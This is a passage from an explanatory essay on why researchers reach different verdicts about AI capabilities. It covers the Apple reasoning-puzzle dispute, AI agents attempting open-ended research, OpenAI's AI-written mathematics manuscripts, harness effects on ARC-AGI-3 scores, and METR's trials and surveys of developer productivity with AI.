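Sejnowski suggested that the models were partly mirroring their interviewers, so we might learn more about the interviewer than about the model. A language model continues the text it receives, so a question that treats nonsense as fact is more likely to get an answer that does the same. Mirroring can't explain everything, since even a clever interviewer can't get a proof from a model that is unable to write one. But because of it, two researchers can each spend an hour with the same model and honestly report opposite impressions, and neither transcript shows everything the model can do.

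### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

The distinction between a missing ability and an unrelated obstacle was at the centre of a public argument in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out a long stretch of working before they answer. The team, based at Apple, distrusted ordinary mathematics benchmarks because of contamination. Models had done worse on the 2025 edition of a school mathematics competition than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants had done better. The team therefore used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

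- **Tower of Hanoi.** Move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping.** Swap the red and blue checkers in a row that has one empty space. With n checkers of each colour, this takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.
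- **Blocks World.** Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern in as few moves as possible.

Shojaee and colleagues took 25 samples per model at each puzzle size and let the models write up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments). Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as a reasoning model, was nearly perfect at Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, and began to fail at around eight disks, which takes 255. It failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

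Two other results suggested that the failures were more than careless mistakes. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the models began to write out less reasoning, even though they had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers included the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, accuracy still collapsed at about the same point. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

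Alex Lawsen published a reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), within days. He thanked the model Claude Opus for doing most of the writing and later described the piece as a joke that had got out of hand, but it raised two serious objections. The first was that a complete list of moves for a large Tower of Hanoi doesn't fit within a model's output limit, so a model that knows the method still fails. When asked for a short program that prints the moves, models did well even with 15 disks. The second was that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. Under the rules, no more than five pairs can cross in a boat with three seats, and the Apple team had scored models as failing on larger groups.

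The arithmetic in the table helps to judge the objection about output limits. It assumes that a model needs about ten tokens to write a move, which is a rough guess, and that its errors are independent.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens to list them | Chance of no error if 99.9% of moves are right | Chance of no error if 99% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 8% |
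| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | under 0.01% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% | under 0.01% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% | under 0.01% |

The 64,000-token limit makes the puzzle impossible from 13 disks, or from 12 if the model writes the list of moves in both its working and its answer. The failures began at around eight disks, where the list takes up a small part of the limit. The objection that some puzzles were impossible is correct, but it also leaves some failures unexplained, because Claude failed the three-pair puzzle, which has a solution.

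The last two columns suggest a less dramatic explanation for the collapse. A model that gets 99% of its moves right will usually finish five disks and almost never finish eight, so the share of puzzles it solves can plunge even if it handles each move equally well. But a constant error rate doesn't fit all of the data either. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, yet it made its first error before move 50 with twelve.

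Later in 2025, in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles. They had models solve Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, and the models still went wrong at around eight disks. In River Crossing, when given only solvable puzzles, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. This is less of a reversal than it sounds, because puzzles with that many pairs are long but not hard. They can only be solved with a boat that has at least four seats, and then repeating a single routine gets everyone across.

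The Apple team was therefore right that these models had trouble carrying out a long procedure step by step, although, as the critics rightly argued, some of the reported failures were not evidence about reasoning. How much this matters depends on which ability a researcher cares about. A model that can write a program to solve Tower of Hanoi has a general method for solving the puzzle, though it may have memorised the program, since the puzzle is a standard exercise for programming students. If it also has a harness that can run the program, it doesn't need to list the moves itself.

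Gary Marcus, who welcomed the Apple results, conceded that many people also fail with eight disks. But he argued that we invented computers to do long, tedious calculations reliably, and that AGI should combine this reliability with human adaptability. That definition of AGI is legitimate, but it sets the standard above what most people can do. A forecaster who only wants to know when machines will match people shouldn't count failure at eight disks as a large gap.

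### Working code, rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) wanted to test AI agents on work that, unlike a puzzle, has no correct answer to check against. They took the main research question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the numbers the model learned in training. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed.

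An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, along with $3,000 for model use, additional computing power for experiments, and open access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had asked collaborators for predictions beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered this question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

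The papers were bad, with one receiving a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on data tables, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same weaknesses as the human reviewers, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

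An unrelated obstacle probably doesn't explain these failures. A software bug crashed the agent 14 times in one run and 5 times in the other, but the papers showed no visible difference in quality. When the researchers repeated one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own harness, most of the same problems recurred. However, the agents had to hand in a paper and couldn't report that they had failed, which may have hurt their performance by pushing them towards writing up negative results.

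The graders were not neutral either, because they knew an AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Peer review is also unreliable. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same submissions, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But most such disagreements would be over borderline papers, and scores of 1 and 2 are far from the borderline. The lack of a human comparison troubles me more. The original researchers had worked on their questions for months, and nobody gave a capable researcher the same six days, so we don't know how much of the gap came from the time limit. Kirgis and colleagues doubt more time would have helped, because both agents had stopped looking for new approaches early on.

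People who accept all of this can still read the result in two ways. The agents can already do much of the work if progress in AI comes mainly from running many experiments and improving a known measure, but they can't yet do the part that matters if it comes mainly from choosing good questions and abandoning bad ideas. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is of each kind. They also disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence, and that their co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgement.

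The title of the team's summary for a general audience, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, is too broad for an experiment with two research questions. It was also too early to say what stronger models would do. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in this kind of research.

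### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematics should be easier to judge, since a proof is either valid or not. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten research problems and gave AI users a week to solve them. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* concluded that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model, claiming full or partial solutions to hundreds of open problems.

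OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the release. The share with errors could be much higher, because people can only correct the errors they find, and few people can check any one of these proofs.

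Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) collects very different verdicts from mathematicians who looked at the manuscripts, mostly taken from interviews in Scientific American. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the day of the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University considered some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he had looked at did a better job of citing other people's work.

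These verdicts are compatible, because Douglas judged the importance of the results, Sutherland their correctness, and Bauerschmidt the writing. A badly written proof can still be correct, but mathematicians want proofs that they can learn from, and they can't easily check one that they can't follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

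The best evidence that the results are correct comes from Lean, the proof-checking software. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae. For the others, readers have to rely on OpenAI's own checks or check the proofs themselves. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. The independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the findings. Infobae's overview of 29 November, almost eight weeks after the release, gives no count of manuscripts that outside experts have confirmed.

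A Lean check also covers less than people may assume. It establishes only that the code proves the statement written in it, so someone still has to compare the statement and the proof with the paper. OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, had both a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the paper, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

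Later work can also confirm a result without confirming the original argument for it. One of the 722 manuscripts claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain region. The Riemann hypothesis implies this, so the claim has been known to be true since the hypothesis was proved in November. That proof doesn't show whether the argument in OpenAI's manuscript was valid.

Even if every manuscript is correct, researchers could disagree about how capable the model is, because OpenAI chose which results to publish. It gave the model about 4,000 problems and released the results it considered significant, in 372 groups, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group answers one problem, that is about 9% of the problems. This rate would be extraordinary for problems that mathematicians had tried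 and failed to solve, but less impressive if nobody had seriously attempted many of them. Several mathematicians suspect that the model itself came up with some of the problems. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. In the February test, mathematicians had chosen the problems in advance, so everyone could see the failures.

Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had also been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. If the allegation is true, it doesn't affect whether the solution is correct, but it makes the solution weaker evidence of what the model can do without their work.

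## Why do researchers see different results from AI systems?

Everyone in the disputes over Apple's puzzles and OpenAI's manuscripts could look up the results. Many other disagreements arise because the people involved have watched different systems do different work, or know only the results that others chose to show them.

### Old models and new ones

In April 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, argued that two groups of people were talking past each other. One group had tried the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and based their opinion on the silly mistakes they saw. The other used the newest models for professional work in programming, mathematics and research, inside harnesses such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that Karpathy thinks both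 groups are right about what they see. Voice mode makes mistakes on very simple questions, while the best coding model OpenAI sells can spend an hour coherently restructuring an entire code base.

Many users don't realise how old their model is. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that ChatGPT's voice mode, when asked, gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. He concluded that it ran on a much weaker model from that period, although people naturally expect the AI they can speak with to be the smartest one. Anyone who used voice mode to judge OpenAI's progress in spring 2026 was testing a model about two years out of date.

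Researchers who test AI systems even a few months apart can get very different results. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness. An accurate description of how models failed the puzzles in March could be badly wrong about the systems on sale six months later.

Karpathy's argument is an informed observation. He didn't survey users or measure how their opinions varied with the model they used. His two groups also differ in more than access, since people who pay for a coding agent may do so because AI had already impressed them. He was also describing users in general. Most AI researchers can use a current model if they want to, so outdated models probably explain less of the disagreement among researchers than among the public.

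### Tasks that a computer can check

Karpathy also explained why progress had been so much faster in programming and mathematics. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and receives a score for each attempt. Training then makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. This takes an enormous number of scores, so they need to be reliable and easy to produce. A computer can run a program against a set of tests or compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, but it has no such test for a condolence letter or advice about changing jobs.

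He also gave a commercial reason, which Willison quotes. Coding tools are worth more to business customers, so the largest share of a developer's team works on improving them.

If Karpathy is right, this kind of training makes models jagged by improving some abilities much more than others. The unevenness might shrink if developers found a way to score open-ended work automatically. According to The Decoder, there were rumours in the summer of 2025 that OpenAI had a "universal verifier" that would do this, but nothing concrete had come out by April 2026.

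Astra's results fit Karpathy's explanation only loosely. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article in The Next Web, reports Artificial Analysis's comparison of Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did better on long knowledge-work tasks, which are usually hard to check, but worse on scientific programming in Python, which is usually easier to check. Karpathy's explanation describes a tendency across many models, so a single release can go against it.

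The mechanism can't be the only cause of jaggedness either, because models are uneven even within one checkable subject. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, but it did worse than people on the problems that people found easy. Across the whole set, its performance on a problem did not correlate with how hard people found it. Part of what looks like jaggedness therefore comes from ranking tasks by how hard they are for us. We expect a system to master the problems we find easy before the ones we find hard, but there is no reason it should if it learned in a different way.

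An invented example shows how much the choice of tasks matters. Suppose a model succeeds at 95% of checkable tasks, up from 60% a year ago, and 40% of open-ended tasks, up from 35%. Two researchers use it every day. One is a programmer who mostly writes and debugs code, so 90% of her tasks are checkable. The other is a theorist who mostly decides which questions are worth studying and drafts arguments, so only 10% of his tasks are checkable.

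| | A year ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Success on checkable tasks | 60% | 95% |
| Success on open-ended tasks | 35% | 40% |
| What the programmer sees | 57.5% | 89.5% |
| What the theorist sees | 37.5% | 45.5% |

The programmer's current success rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%, and the theorist's is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 40% = 45.5%. She reports that the model does nearly everything she asks and has improved by 32 percentage points in a year, while he reports that it fails more often than it succeeds and has improved by 8. Both reports are accurate, but they disagree about how capable the model is and how fast it is improving.

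Two researchers who report different success rates could explain the difference in a few minutes by comparing their rates for each kind of task. They would be wrong only if they treated their own figure as a measure of AI's general capability. To forecast when a model could completely take over either researcher's job, both would have to track progress on open-ended tasks, which has been slow.

Results from real users are harder to compare because people change what they ask for. If the theorist stops giving the model open-ended work after a few failures, his success rate will rise even though the model hasn't changed.

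### Two harnesses, one model

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, where Astra's score depended so much on its harness, are simple games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal as it plays. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the scoring. For each level a model completes, the foundation divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the model took, and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25% for that level, and a model that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Astra's score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean it solved 62.7% of the games.

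The two harnesses differ in what they let the model remember. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and to condense the history when it grew too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

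| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The score depended heavily on reasoning effort with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since ARC Prize bases each result on a single run.

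Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the work of getting a system to perform at its best. A tester who used the Standard harness at the low effort setting would have reported 17.5% for a model that could score 99.9%. A reader who doesn't know how hard the tester tried can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or the tester's settings.

OpenAI had already found out how much memory mattered when it examined GPT-5.6 Sol's surprisingly poor attempts at the same benchmark. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI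 retained the reasoning and summarised long histories instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI benefits from higher scores, of course, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed an even larger effect.

### Which score should count?

ARC Prize uses Astra's 62.7% score to compare it with other companies' models, because the Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. If each company used its own memory features, nobody could tell whether a higher score came from a better model or from better software around it. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with this interface.

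Another reason the foundation distrusts elaborate harnesses is that they can fail on games they weren't built for. Before the benchmark's release, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tested them on the rest. One harness took Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model still scored 0% on another. A harness built around particular games can contain much of the solution, so the model's score partly reflects the work of the people who built the harness.

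This second reason is much weaker against the Provider Adapter. OpenAI uses the same memory features in ChatGPT and Codex, so it didn't build them around these games, and Astra scored its 99.9% on games that the foundation keeps off the public Internet. OpenAI also points out that it trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning. The Standard harness removes that access, but the people who set the human baseline could remember their thinking from a move earlier. By Firestone's rule of testing people and machines under the same constraints, the Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, though the Standard harness is fairer for comparing models with each other.

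ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. The Standard score is the right one for ranking companies' models, and the other is the right one for judging what a customer can get out of Astra.

Some large jumps don't isolate the effect of a harness. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, announced that Claude Opus 5 had scored 99.95% with its software, compared with 30.16% on the foundation's leaderboard. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes an agent that could write and run code, and that produced 734 scripts across 25 games. The public set has 25 games, whereas the leaderboard uses hidden ones. The two runs therefore seem to differ in their tools and games as well as their memory. The foundation warns against using the public games to measure progress, and it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

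### Which results people hear about

Nobody can try every system on every task, so researchers learn about most results from demonstrations, news reports and complaints. OpenAI's article about GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a video of the model solving all six levels of a game. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. The video accurately shows that game, but the model scored 38.3% across all the public games, so someone who saw only the video would greatly overestimate its overall performance.

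Clips of real failures can mislead just as badly, because a reliable model can look unreliable if users post its failures more often than its successes. Suppose users give a model 1,000 tasks and it completes 800. They post one in ten failures, because failures are funnier, but only one in a hundred successes, which makes 20 failures and 8 successes. People who know the model only from these posts see it succeed 29% of the time, although its real success rate is 80%.

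News reports can also leave out the conditions that produced a score. After Astra's release, many outlets compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had made the same comparison, later explained that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

Even readers of the same web page may see different figures, depending on when they visit. Emily Forlini, a journalist at Fortune, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement and found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's reported hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy criticised re-running tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen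 of the AI company Snorkel AI was less concerned, saying that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch, but he wants companies to explain what changed when they revise a figure.

### Guessing the rest from one answer

Even an accurate, well-documented result covers only the tasks someone tried, so people have to guess how the system would do on others. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make these guesses. They asked people online to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed each person how a model had answered a different question and let them revise the estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks that included academic subjects, law and reasoning puzzles.

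People usually kept their estimates when Vafa and colleagues paired questions at random, so they weren't treating each answer as evidence about every other question. To study the revisions, the researchers trained a small language model to predict them. It predicted a revision 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. If this holds outside the experiment, more people will change their minds after seeing a clip of a failure than after seeing a clip of a success.

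The team then compared the predicted beliefs with what eight models could do. GPT-4, the strongest of the eight, came first when misplaced trust and misplaced doubt counted equally, but last when the team penalised misplaced trust very heavily, as someone might when asking for medical advice. A strong model's many good answers can lead people to trust it on questions it gets wrong.

Vafa and colleagues describe how a better model could serve someone worse. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who sees the stronger model solve the harder calculus problems may give it all their mathematics, including the single-variable calculus it gets wrong. The user of the weaker model gives it only arithmetic and gets no wrong answers.

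The evidence that strong models mislead people more is thin, however. Under the heaviest penalty, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and Alpaca, a far weaker model, scored 0.392. At that setting, the score is roughly the average probability people gave to the model being wrong on questions it did get wrong. So people would have given either model a bit more than a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The team estimated the scores from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so a gap of 0.013 could easily be due to chance. The evidence that people misjudged all eight models is stronger.

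Dreyfuss and Raux asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance on mathematics problems. People lost more confidence when it failed an easy problem, and gained more when it solved a hard one. This is sensible when judging a person, since someone who fails at simple sums will probably fail at algebra, but it was a mistake with ChatGPT 3.5, whose success on a problem was unrelated to how hard people find it.

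They also tested this reaction outside the laboratory, with a chatbot that answers parenting questions. They showed parents and expecting parents some of its mistakes, which were all equally useless as answers. Some were understandable misreadings of the question, and others were bizarre. Afterwards, 49% of those who saw the understandable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the bizarre ones. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, so the strangeness of a mistake was a poor guide to the chatbot's quality.

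The participants in these experiments were not AI researchers, who should know not to judge a model as they would a person. But knowing about the problem may not be enough to avoid it. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on using language models to simulate people in behavioural research, warns that researchers make similar assumptions. It cites models that can define a concept correctly but then fail to recognise examples of it.

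No one seems to have replicated the experiment by Vafa and colleagues with newer models. The closest later work is *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), in which people predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on behalf of a user. Their predictions were much closer to what other people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. This supports the idea that people expect AI systems to behave as they would themselves, but the study concerns preferences, not ability. Vafa and colleagues expected people to change how they judge models as they got to know them, and two years of daily use may have made researchers better at judging what models can do.

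### Would better access end the disagreement?

Giving everyone the best model and a good harness would help with disagreements that come from using different systems, such as when people judge AI by an outdated voice mode. It would not have settled the disagreement between OpenAI and ARC Prize, which applied different standards to the same two Astra scores that they both accepted. OpenAI declared the start of an AGI era, while ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

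Anthropic's staff are a better test, since they can use the company's models before anyone else and share a workplace and many of the same tools. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview reported a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks. The company also asked 18 people whether the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. According to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*, one of them thought it could, so the staff mostly agreed on this question.

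A longer survey about the same model produced less agreement. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz reads its results as "almost 50/50" on whether Mythos could handle ambiguous week-long tasks, with more confidence about clearly defined ones. Even with full access to the model, the staff were far from certain about open-ended work, where answers are hard to check.

These surveys also show that even people with the best access rely on impressions. When Anthropic assessed an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the model had already reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) found that Anthropic had based its judgement of the model's capabilities primarily on a survey of 16 employees. An engineer who uses the model to fix code and a scientist who uses it to choose experiments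 have the same access but see different results, like the programmer and the theorist. To compare their judgements properly, Anthropic would have to give them the same tasks as well as the same model.

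## How accurate are impressions of AI when they are checked?

Two researchers who give a model the same tasks can compare their judgements, but both may be wrong about how much it helps them. Someone who does a job with AI knows how long it took, but can only guess how long it would have taken without it. A randomised trial can measure both on average, and METR ran one in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to do their work when they could use AI. Afterwards, the programmers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

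### A coin flip for every task

The trial had 16 developers, all regular contributors to large open-source projects. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks that their project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI.

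The researchers then flipped a simulated coin for almost every task to decide whether the developer could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The coin flip matters because developers who choose for themselves will use AI on the tasks where they expect it to help, and those tasks may be quicker anyway. With random assignment, the two sets of tasks differ only by luck. Having the developers write their lists first also matters. Earlier studies counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, and both can rise without anyone getting more done. In this trial, developers wrote 47% more code per hour of predicted work when they could use AI, but still took longer to finish.

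The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts to predict the result and paid them more for better guesses.

| | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% shorter |
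| Measured | 19% longer |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers thought it had taken about 80.

The slowdown itself is fairly uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so AI may have made almost no difference to how long these developers took. The evidence that they overestimated AI's help is much stronger, because the 20% saving they estimated lies far outside that interval.

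The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, and their predictions for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. The slowdown was calculated from times they logged themselves. But each developer did only about 15 tasks, once each, and the tasks ranged from minutes to hours of work. A difference of 19% would be hard to notice under those conditions, even for someone paying attention.

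That explains why the developers could miss a slowdown, but not why nearly everyone guessed a speed-up. One possible reason is that working with AI takes less effort. In screen recordings, developers who could use AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said the work felt easier. The developers may have assumed that easier work was also faster, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence for or against this.

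We cannot infer from the trial how much AI helps programmers in general. The developers knew their code extremely well, which left less for AI to contribute, and the models lacked information about the projects' unwritten conventions. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speed-ups on new projects or unfamiliar code. The models are also several generations old. The trial is still useful evidence about impressions, because developers don't necessarily get better at noticing a speed-up when the models improve.

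### Why the repeat went wrong

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, after developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, it reported data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

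METR believes the true speed-up is probably larger, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers than before refused to take part, since they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

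A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes ten hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to nine and a half hours each and the other two to one hour each, which reduces her total time from 100 hours to 78, a saving of 22%. If she keeps those two tasks out of the trial, it measures a saving of 5%.

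Developers made these refusals partly because AI had become more useful and partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so they gave up less money by refusing. Some developers also finished fewer of the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent was working.

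The argument for a larger speed-up also assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up. In the first trial, similar developers were wrong about whether AI sped them up at all, and many kept using Cursor afterwards. A developer who refuses to work without AI may value it for making the work more pleasant rather than faster. METR's belief that developers are faster now rests largely on conversations with them, so it is partly an impression too. The belief is reasonable, given how much the tools had improved, but METR says its data are only very weak evidence about the size of the change.

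### Faster work and more valuable work

Because trials had become so difficult, METR also tried asking better questions. From February to April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, doctoral students and company founders. It asked them to estimate two kinds of uplift. Speed uplift is how many times longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. Value uplift is how many times more valuable a person's work is with AI than without it.

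Speed uplift and value uplift can differ greatly. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours of her week as she would have without AI. She spends the other four hours having an AI build a website, which would have taken her 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the same week's work would have taken 156 hours, so her speed uplift is 156/40, or 3.9x. But she would never have spent 120 hours on a website. If the website is worth no more than whatever she would otherwise have done in those four hours, AI added no value that week, and her value uplift is 1x.

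The median respondent reported a speed uplift of 3x. METR asked about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR had designed two of these questions to be roughly equivalent. In one, respondents estimated how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and in the other, they estimated what fraction of the value would have remained. The answers differed noticeably, so reported uplift depends partly on the question's wording.

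Respondents also estimated that their value uplift in March 2025, around the time of METR's first trial, was 1.3x. That is closer to what the developers in the trial had believed than to the slowdown METR measured. The developers thought AI had cut their task time by 20%, which is a speed uplift of 1.25x. However, the respondents were different people from those developers, and value is not the same as speed.

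METR's own employees gave lower estimates of value uplift than any other group. METR lists four possible reasons:

- They know that people overestimated AI's help in the first trial, and have corrected their own estimates towards the truth.
- They know about that trial and have corrected too far.
- They do different work from the other respondents.
- They are less able to switch to the tasks where AI adds the most value.

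METR tentatively thinks its staff have corrected their estimates in the right direction. But nobody measured how much AI helped METR's staff or anyone else in the survey, so the low estimates are as unverified as the high ones. METR's staff also knew its trial best, so if the trial was misleading, it would have misled them most.

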